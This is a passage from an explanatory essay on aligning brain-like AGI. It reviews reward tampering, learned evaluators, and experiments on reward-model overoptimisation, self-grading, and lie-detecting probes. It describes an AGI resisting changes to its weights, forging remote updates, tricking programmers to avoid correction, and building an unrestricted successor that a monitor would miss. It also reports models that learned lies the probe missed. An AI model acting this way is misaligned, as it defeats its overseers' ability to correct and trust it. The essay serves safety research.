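One reader pointed out that LeCun's intrinsic cost reads the learned representation of the world instead of raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might make the first kind of misjudgement less common, but thought it would make the labelling harder. For example, if someone feels physically well but is psychologically distressed, the right label depends on which of these the AI is thinking about. He also couldn't see how a fixed module could go on reading a representation that keeps changing. Another reader proposed making the world model's higher levels learn so slowly that they hardly change in five years.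 People and safety checks could then keep up, but a machine that slow to form new ideas would be of little use for research.

That reader expanded the comments into a post, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), which suggests adding an "Altruism Controller". It would record how much of a plan's appeal normally comes from social drives and how much from things like saving power. For example, saving power should dominate when the robot plans a hand movement, but people's happiness should dominate when it plans a day. If the balance looked wrong for the situation, the controller would make the robot plan again. The post concedes that a robot able to tamper with itself could reach both the controller and the "immutable" cost. It also suggests training parts of the critic to check plans against human standards in ethics and science. Byrnes replied that he had no idea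 what code would do this, even if a single person set the standards.

### What each limit costs

If the learner can't write to the assessors' settings, it can't simply raise its valence estimate. But this limit is hard to enforce. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and a learner restricted to ordinary actions might similarly find a way to change the assessors' settings. Even without such a bug, it can change its assessors by arranging what they learn, as a runner might by thinking about running while taking a hot shower. The limit would also stop a learner from directly removing a reaction it recognised as a phobia. It would have to ask its programmers to do so, and they would have to judge whether the request was honest.

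Making the steering module unchangeable protects the rules for when to override an assessor and what to replace its estimate with, but it also locks in the programmers' mistakes. Byrnes would rather let programmers change these rules while the AGI is running. If separate assessors estimate how far a thought serves curiosity, altruism and other drives, and the module takes a weighted average, then changing the weights immediately alters the AGI's long-term plans, which he compares to steering a car. In LeCun's design, a learned module controls a similar set of weights. A reader pointed out that an AGI with long-term goals would want to stop people from changing the weights, and Byrnes agreed and added this to his post. If programmers make changes remotely, the AGI could also forge them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019)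 describes a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself one that always gives the maximum reward.

Another of Byrnes's readers suggested hiding the reward signal from the world-model. If the AGI never received its reward as an input, it might form no concept of reward and so not want it. The reader admitted that this would fail as soon as the AGI looked at the variables in its own program. It might fail sooner, because the AGI could notice which of its thoughts persist and infer what the hidden signal had been. Hiding the signal would also remove a safeguard, because an AGI that couldn't observe its own evaluations would find it harder to learn where its judgement is unreliable.

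Separate sensors keep the learner's picture of the world from affecting ground truth. Byrnes's steering module has such sensors, and in a robot they could read the battery level directly. LeCun's intrinsic cost instead takes its input from perception and the world model, so an error in either can corrupt it. But it is much easier to build a sensor for battery level than for another person's distress, and signals that matter more to people are more likely to need learned perception. The learner can also interfere with a separate sensor from outside, for instance by covering a camera.

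### Programmers who write the values themselves

Programmers could also use their access to the assessors to set the AGI's goals directly, instead of waiting for rewards to do it. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* compares this to a teenager whose idol says the moon is wonderful. Moon posters and astronaut training then become more appealing to the teenager, because both thoughts include the moon. Similarly, programmers would find the neurons that represent "human flourishing" in the AGI's world-model and give them a very high valence, and they might set the valence of everything else to zero.

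Under those settings, the thought of recharging the battery would score zero, but the thought of recharging it to help people flourish would score well. Byrnes doubts that a real system could work out every useful habit from one goal, so he would let useful thoughts gradually regain some value of their own. The programmers would have to make the edit after the AGI had learned the concept but before it could resist.

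Byrnes argues that the edited AGI would not trick itself. Someone who loves the moon does not want to believe that a paper circle taped to the ceiling is the moon, because he judges that plan by his present values. A reader replied that people often settle for such substitutes. Some bodybuilders inject oil to make their muscles look bigger, and people who value "peace and harmony" often just avoid conflict. Anyone who already counts the paper circle as the moon will also use that standard to decide whether to change his mind. Byrnes answered that the bodybuilders may have other motives. That may be true, but the objection still applies to an AGI whose programmers picked out a slightly wrong concept.

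*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* rates the plan as one of the two best available because it is simple and specific. Byrnes has become less comfortable with it. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he worries that it conflicts with continuous learning, since the AGI's concepts will change after the edit. He is also uneasy that the AGI's motives would be so unlike those of any agent that has ever existed.

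### The channel that has to stay open

None of these limits can stop the learner from influencing its scores through its thoughts. An assessor that didn't read the current thought would give every thought the same score, so the steering module couldn't use the scores to choose between thoughts. But if the score depends on the thought, the learner can change the score by changing what it thinks.

Designers can narrow this channel by letting the assessor read fewer features of a plan. An assessor that reads ten yes-or-no features can receive 1,024 different patterns, and if one pattern in a hundred gets a badly inflated score, the learner has about ten of them to find. An assessor that reads only three of those features can receive eight patterns, and probably none of them gets an inflated score. However, each pattern now covers 128 kinds of plan. If two plans differ only in the seven unread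 features, the assessor will give them the same score, even if one injures somebody and the other doesn't.

### Which agents have a reason to tamper

Security measures try to make tampering difficult. Everitt and colleagues asked which agents would have no reason to try, however capable they became.

In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. Under one definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's action through its reward function to its reward, the agent has no instrumental goal to change that function. A chain shows only that the agent could have such a goal.

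One of their examples is a small grid containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function starts out wrong and rewards the agent for rocks. The reward function has one setting for each kind of object, which can be +1 or −1. The agent can flip a setting by stepping on its square. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects both settings.

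An ordinary agent maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state at time t and Θₜ the settings in force then. Suppose it can reach two rocks and one diamond. With both settings at +1 it can earn 3 per step, but after an honest correction it can earn only 1, so it flips the settings. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

where k is the moment at which it makes the plan. Like the agent that Dewey described, it has no reason to flip the settings. What the agent does about the user depends on whether it takes its own future changes into account.

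| Agent | How it plans | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | By whatever settings will be in force | Sets both to +1 and collects everything |
| Current function, expects to change | By present settings, knowing that later settings will guide its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignores change | By present settings, as if they would guide all its later actions | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
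| Direct learner | By the intended function, with the user's corrections as evidence | Goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual learner | By the settings it would have had if it had followed a fixed safe policy | Collects diamonds |

The AGI that would trick its programmer so it can keep working on a cancer cure is like the agent that avoids the user. Designers might prefer an agent that ignores future changes to itself, but such an agent wouldn't protect its reward function from accidents either. It is also unclear how to make a brain-like AGI ignore these changes, because it can think about the possibility that people will retrain it.

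The guarantees for agents that use their current reward function assume, among other things, that the function is private, meaning that it has no direct effect on the world. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent whose function is visible may want to change it to convince others that it will cooperate. A brain-like AGI would violate this assumption if its programmers read the scorecard and acted on it. Their read access, which they need for monitoring, would then give the learner a reason to alter its assessors.

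The results also leave out gaming, since Everitt and colleagues define tampering as interference with the reward process itself.

### Feedback that the learner can't steer

Assessors need feedback, so designers also want to keep the learner from steering what the assessors learn from it. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong and colleagues defined two standards for this. A learning process is unriggable if the goal it is expected to produce is the same whatever the agent does. It is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts that the agent can't affect.

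Suppose the solar-cell AGI doesn't know whether its customer wants cheap cells or durable ones, and thinks both equally likely. It would score 10 for making cheap cells if that turned out to be the goal, and 6 for making durable ones if that did. Asking the customer has an expected score of 8. Asking a sales manager who always says "cheap" has an expected score of 10, so the AGI rigs the process by asking the manager.

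If a fair coin toss set the goal, and the AGI could only choose in advance whether heads meant cheap or durable, the process would be unriggable, because both goals would be equally likely whatever the AGI chose. The AGI could still influence the process, because its choice would determine which goal a given toss produced. The process would be uninfluenceable if the AGI could learn only what the customer already wanted.

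Everitt and colleagues note that an agent using uninfluenceable learning might interrogate the user by force to learn the goal sooner. A direct learner also needs its designers to specify how the user's behaviour reflects the user's wishes. If they assume a sensible user, the learner will misread feedback that it has corrupted.

Another method, decoupled approval, proposed by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues in 2020, leaves the agent able to corrupt its feedback but is meant to remove the incentive to do so. The agent takes one action but asks for approval of another, drawn independently from the same options. Suppose the agent is equally likely to work honestly or to tamper, and that whenever it tampers, it receives an approval score of 1 for whichever action it asked about.

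| Action it asks about | Answer while working honestly | Answer while tampering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Tampering | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent had asked about the action it took each time, tampering would have scored 1 and honest work 0.8. With decoupling, honest work scores higher because tampering inflates the answers about both actions. This result depends on how the corruption works. If the tampered channel returned 1 for tampering and −1 for honest work, tampering would average 0 and honest work −0.1, so the agent would learn to tamper.

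Ramana Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated 3D world, to test whether agents tamper with their feedback. Most simulations deliver reward through a channel the agent can't touch, but REALab passes feedback through blocks that the agent can push around. Agents trained with ordinary feedback learned to interfere with the blocks, while agents trained with decoupled approval learned the intended task.

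Byrnes's circuit does the opposite of decoupling, because it credits the thought that is active when a correction arrives. Programmers could add decoupled corrections by having people judge plans that the AGI has considered but not carried out. Those people would have to understand the plans, and their approval would still be based on a forecast of the results.

### A successor without the limits

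These permissions apply to only one machine. An AGI that can write software could build a second AI with no restrictions on its assessors, or with only the drive the first AGI most wanted to serve. It could do this without changing its own settings, so a monitor that looked only for forbidden writes would miss this. The AGI could also persuade a person to build the successor, or write a research paper explaining how.

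Designers could limit the AGI's access to computers and check the programs it writes, but an AGI built to do research would need some computer access and would have to write some programs. Designers could also train an assessor to recognise plans to build an unrestricted successor and give those plans a low valence. But the assessor might not recognise a plan to "automate the testing" as a plan to build an AI.

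## What have experiments with learned evaluators in AI training shown?

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so the nearest tests come from language models. Developers train these partly on scores from learned evaluators, usually reward models. A reward model is a network that learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers they would prefer. The language model corresponds to the learner, and the reward model to an assessor.

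### Where the two scores part

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised too hard for a learned reward model's score. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model for a smaller model's score, the proxy score, while tracking the large model's score, which they treated as the true score. Both scores rose at first, but then the true score levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising.

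The experiments used two optimisation methods. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model is trained to raise its proxy score. Byrnes's steering module does both, using its verdict to choose between thoughts and to train the learner.

To measure how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence. It is zero if every answer is as likely as it was at the start, and it grows as the probabilities change. If d is its square root, the true score R follows

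R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α sets the early gain and β the later loss, with different values for each method. The table uses made-up values for best-of-n selection, α = 1 and β = 0.2, and a proxy score equal to d.

| Answers compared | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
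| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

With these values, the true score peaks at about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000.

Bell-curve errors, like those in the earlier example of a learner comparing 1,000 thoughts, would make each gain in the proxy score raise the true score by less, but they would never make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any that the reward model had learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep favouring length well after extra length stops helping.

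Larger reward models and more labels reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely did better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the reward model more, since the true score peaked at almost the same distance for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they warn that a learner capable of deliberately manipulating its evaluator might not follow their formulas.

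Later work has found the same decline with other training methods and model sizes, according to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). The newest result concerns how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a reward model of 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The achievable gain in true score grew roughly in proportion to

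√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the designers allow. The fit was very close, with an R² of 97% to 99%. Raising K brings more real improvement until K reaches about log M, and after that it mostly gives the learner room to exploit errors. Labels are a slow way to raise the ceiling. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases log M from 9.2 to 12.6, which allows only about 17% more gain.

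The proof behind this formula assumes that someone chose the comparisons before knowing which answers the learner would have to choose between. A steering module instead corrects whatever thought is active at the time, so its labels are better targeted and the ceiling may not apply to it.

### When the learner grades itself

A reward model is a separate network from the learner. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) instead tested language models that graded their own answers. Two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, did simple arithmetic, judged whether film reviews were positive, and summarised news stories. In one condition, the model received its own grade as its reward. In another, it graded itself but was rewarded according to an outside measure of accuracy, whatever grade it gave. In a control condition, it gave no grade and received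 the outside measure as its reward.

On summaries, the 8-billion-parameter model that set its own reward soon earned about 0.95 out of 1, but its accuracy was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control model. Some of the inflation occurred without the reward, since models whose grades were ignored still overrated their summaries by 0.55, compared with 0.92 for models rewarded by their own grades. On film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, the self-rewarded models overrated their work by only about 0.20.

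The shared training rule in the coating example led to much the same result, but the models did not always neglect the task. The 7-billion-parameter model kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades.

Other experimenters reward a model for confidence, which they calculate from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, without using any ground truth. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), accuracy rose along with confidence, and random rewards did not do as well. But this method works only while confidence and correctness go together. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that a small model rewarded for low uncertainty about each next word ended up writing the same character repeatedly, whatever the question. A different measure of confidence improved the same model without this collapse.

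### Rewards that read internal states

The closest thing to a thought assessor in current AI is a probe, a small classifier that uses a language model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) to estimate something about the model, such as whether it is lying.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether training with a lie-detecting probe makes a model honest. They built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicted the background. They trained the probe on 5% of the set and used it to help simulated labellers, who preferred lies unless the probe flagged them. Truthful answers scored 1, lies the probe detected scored −1, and lies it missed scored 2. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on the labels.

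If the probe catches a share t of lies, a learner that lies indiscriminately earns 2 − 3t on average. Telling the truth earns 1, so indiscriminate lying is better only if t is below one third. With reinforcement learning, however, models became overwhelmingly deceptive even when the probe caught as many as 70% of lies. Indiscriminate lying would earn less than telling the truth at that level, so training must have favoured the lies that the probe missed. Byrnes predicts the same for an AGI that can tell which violations its overseers will catch.

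| Training method | Lies the probe caught | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 22% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 82% | 15% |

Direct preference optimisation, in the last row, learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. The model doesn't try out answers of its own during training, so it has less chance to discover what the probe misses. Its rate of lying stayed below 25% at realistic levels of detection.

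Penalizing KL divergence from the starting model also helped. When the probe caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were lies that the probe missed. When the probe caught about 90% of lies, the penalty mattered much less.

Both safeguards have drawbacks. Catching more than 99% of lies meant flagging over 10% of truthful answers. When Cundy and Gleave used a reward model that was better at distinguishing caught lies from missed ones, the probe had to catch about 75% of lies, instead of about 60%, before training produced an honest model. A more capable system might therefore need a better probe, though they found no clear trend across learners of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

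Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Features as Rewards*. At Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, they trained a 12-billion-parameter model to make fewer false claims. Probes learned to reproduce the verdicts of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used web search to judge claims and attempted corrections. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims. The model then had to keep, withdraw or correct each one, and other probes scored the result. Calculating these rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini directly.

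The complete system made 58% fewer false claims, but only part of that reduction came from training on the probes. The untrained model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, already made roughly 31% fewer. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from the model itself becoming less prone to error, 13 from successful corrections, and 35 from the model writing more carefully after corrections were inserted into the text as it wrote.

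The model does not seem to have learned to fool the probes. It made about as many claims per answer after training as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not become vaguer, and the probes still identified good corrections as well as they had before training. However, Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so any consistent mistakes it made would be hard to detect. Prasad and colleagues did also check samples by hand. They think learning the task was easier for the model than getting around the probes, and that this could change with more training than their 360 steps.

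In both experiments the probe was fixed, and it did not read the learner's activations during training. Cundy and Gleave used their probe only to label the ready-made answers. In their reinforcement learning runs, a reward model trained on those labels then scored what the learner wrote. Prasad and colleagues used probes to score the learner's text, but the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed that text. The learner therefore could not gain in either experiment by changing how its own activations represented what it wrote. In Byrnes's circuit, by contrast, the assessors read the learner's current thoughts directly.

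A small experiment by Wehner and Fritz (2025), reported in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, comes closer to that arrangement. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on toxic comments and penalized it whenever a probe detected toxicity in its current activations. The gradient ran through the frozen probe into the model, which gave the model more information about its evaluator than Byrnes's learner would have.

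The probe's score was how often it ranked a toxic example above a harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. The probe that the model was trained against scored 94.2%, compared with 97.4% when no probe was used in training. A new probe, trained afterwards on the changed model, scored 97.3%, so retraining restored almost all of the lost accuracy.

The penalty itself made little difference, since 35% of answers were toxic with it and 38% without. When Wehner and Fritz instead used a probe to choose between pairs of finished answers, toxicity fell from 23% to 14%, and probes not used in training still worked well. They ran each experiment once and tested 100 prompts, so the penalty's three-point difference amounts to three answers. Toxicity is also easy to see in the text, which makes it easy to label examples for a new probe, but a secret plan would not be easy to see or label.

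### Several evaluators, and a preference for low estimates

One way to avoid a single evaluator's errors is to use several and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose five evaluators give one solar-cell design scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9, and all give another design 4.5. The first design has the higher average, 5 to 4.5, because of one outlying score. The second ranks higher if designs are judged by their lowest score, 4.5 to 4, or by the average minus half the variance, 4.5 to 3.

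Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared these three rules in a set-up like Gao's, with five reward models. In some runs they made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among people. For best-of-n selection, the ensembles raised the final true score by about 30% over single reward models when the labels were correct, and by about 75% when a quarter were wrong. The true score did not decline under the two cautious rules, even with 12,500 answers to choose from, but it did decline under averaging when labels were wrong.

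In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty on drift. With a single reward model, eliminating the decline took a penalty 20 times stronger, which sacrificed much of the improvement.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules follow from one formula,

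score = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

where r is an evaluator's score, E is the average over evaluators, and β sets how cautious the rule is. (It has nothing to do with Gao's β.) A very large β gives the plain average, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. The variance rule is an approximation, and a poor one when evaluators disagree strongly. For the first solar cell, with β = 1, the full formula gives 4.2, whereas the variance rule gives 3, which is lower than any of the five evaluators scored it.

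Disagreement among evaluators is a useful warning only if they make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained their five reward models on the same labels, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. If the labels had misled all five in the same way, the models would have agreed on the wrong answer, as the man's assessors do about the bakery.

An evaluator can also be trained to score pessimistically. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a language model trained with such a reward model did better without a penalty for drifting from its starting point than with one. Without the penalty, a language model trained with an ordinary reward model exploited that reward model. The result matters for brain-like AGI because such a system may have no starting point worth staying close to.

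Penalties on drift from a good starting point can help a lot, depending on the reward model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reinforcement learning with such a penalty raised a model's win rate from 26.3% to 52.8% at 3 billion parameters, but only from 12.8% to 16.9% at half a billion. Resetting the reference during training, so that the penalty measured drift from a more recent version of the model, sometimes worked better. In Gao's experiments, by contrast, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It kept the true score from falling but did not raise its peak.

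### Fresh labels

Retraining the evaluator on the learner's latest answers is the remedy most like the steering module's corrections. Gao and colleagues predicted from their formula that splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the true score. Four rounds would add 1.4βd, and going from four to eight would add only another 0.7βd.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a language model of 410 million parameters over four rounds. In each round, a large reward model labelled the current learner's answers to 1,000 instructions, and a new small reward model learned from the labels. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the learner had drifted far enough from its original state. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even when the learner drifted far, as long as it restarted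 each round from that original state.

Part of this improvement came from having more labels, since pooling the labels from every round gave the best results. But using only the newest labels also prevented the collapse, even though there were no more of them than in the first round, so it also helps if labels describe what the learner is doing now. Averaging the old and new reward models was not clearly better than using the newest one. Improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and a small gap between the proxy and true scores remained after four.

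A learner that had already over-optimised was much harder to repair. When Wolf and colleagues let the learner continue from where the last round had ended, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though its reward model kept getting new labels. Restarting from a mixture of the old and new learners worked better on average, but not in the worst runs.

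### How far the analogy holds

Language models begin by imitating people. Gao's learners had copied human demonstrations before they were trained with a reward model, and Cundy and Gleave started with a model already trained to be honest. A penalty for drifting from the starting model therefore kept these learners close to fairly good behaviour. Byrnes's learner starts with outputs no more useful than random ones, so staying close to its starting point would only keep it from learning. Designers could instead penalise drift from a recent version. That would slow the learner's changes and leave more time for corrections, but it would preserve bad habits as well as good ones.

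Most of the experiments also kept the evaluator fixed, whereas thought assessors would keep learning throughout the AGI's life. The results on fresh labels suggest that this continued learning is an advantage, but a smaller one than the best figures imply, because those came from learners that returned to their original state each round. A brain-like AGI would keep what it had learned, as did the learner that failed to recover.

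Faster corrections could make up for some of this. Wolf's learners trained for 6,000 steps on each reward model before a new one replaced it. A steering module with a good sensor can correct an assessor within a second, before the learner has had time to exploit the error. But if a plan takes a year to show results, the learner would have longer to exploit its assessors than any of the learners in these experiments had.

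The assessors would also have to stay accurate as the learner changed. Prasad's probes still worked after 360 training steps, but those steps had altered the model only slightly. A brain-like AGI would form new concepts over years, and its assessors would need ground truth to learn what the new activity meant. Whenever the steering module used their estimates in place of ground truth, the assessors would be learning from their own estimates, which none of the retrained reward models did.

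These experiments cover only some of the ways to game an assessor. The learners wrote short answers, and training favoured those that the evaluator overrated. Unlike the agents in REALab, the learners could not tamper with their feedback, except for the models that set their own reward by grading themselves. They also could not delay an unfavourable test, because the experimenters decided when new labels arrived.
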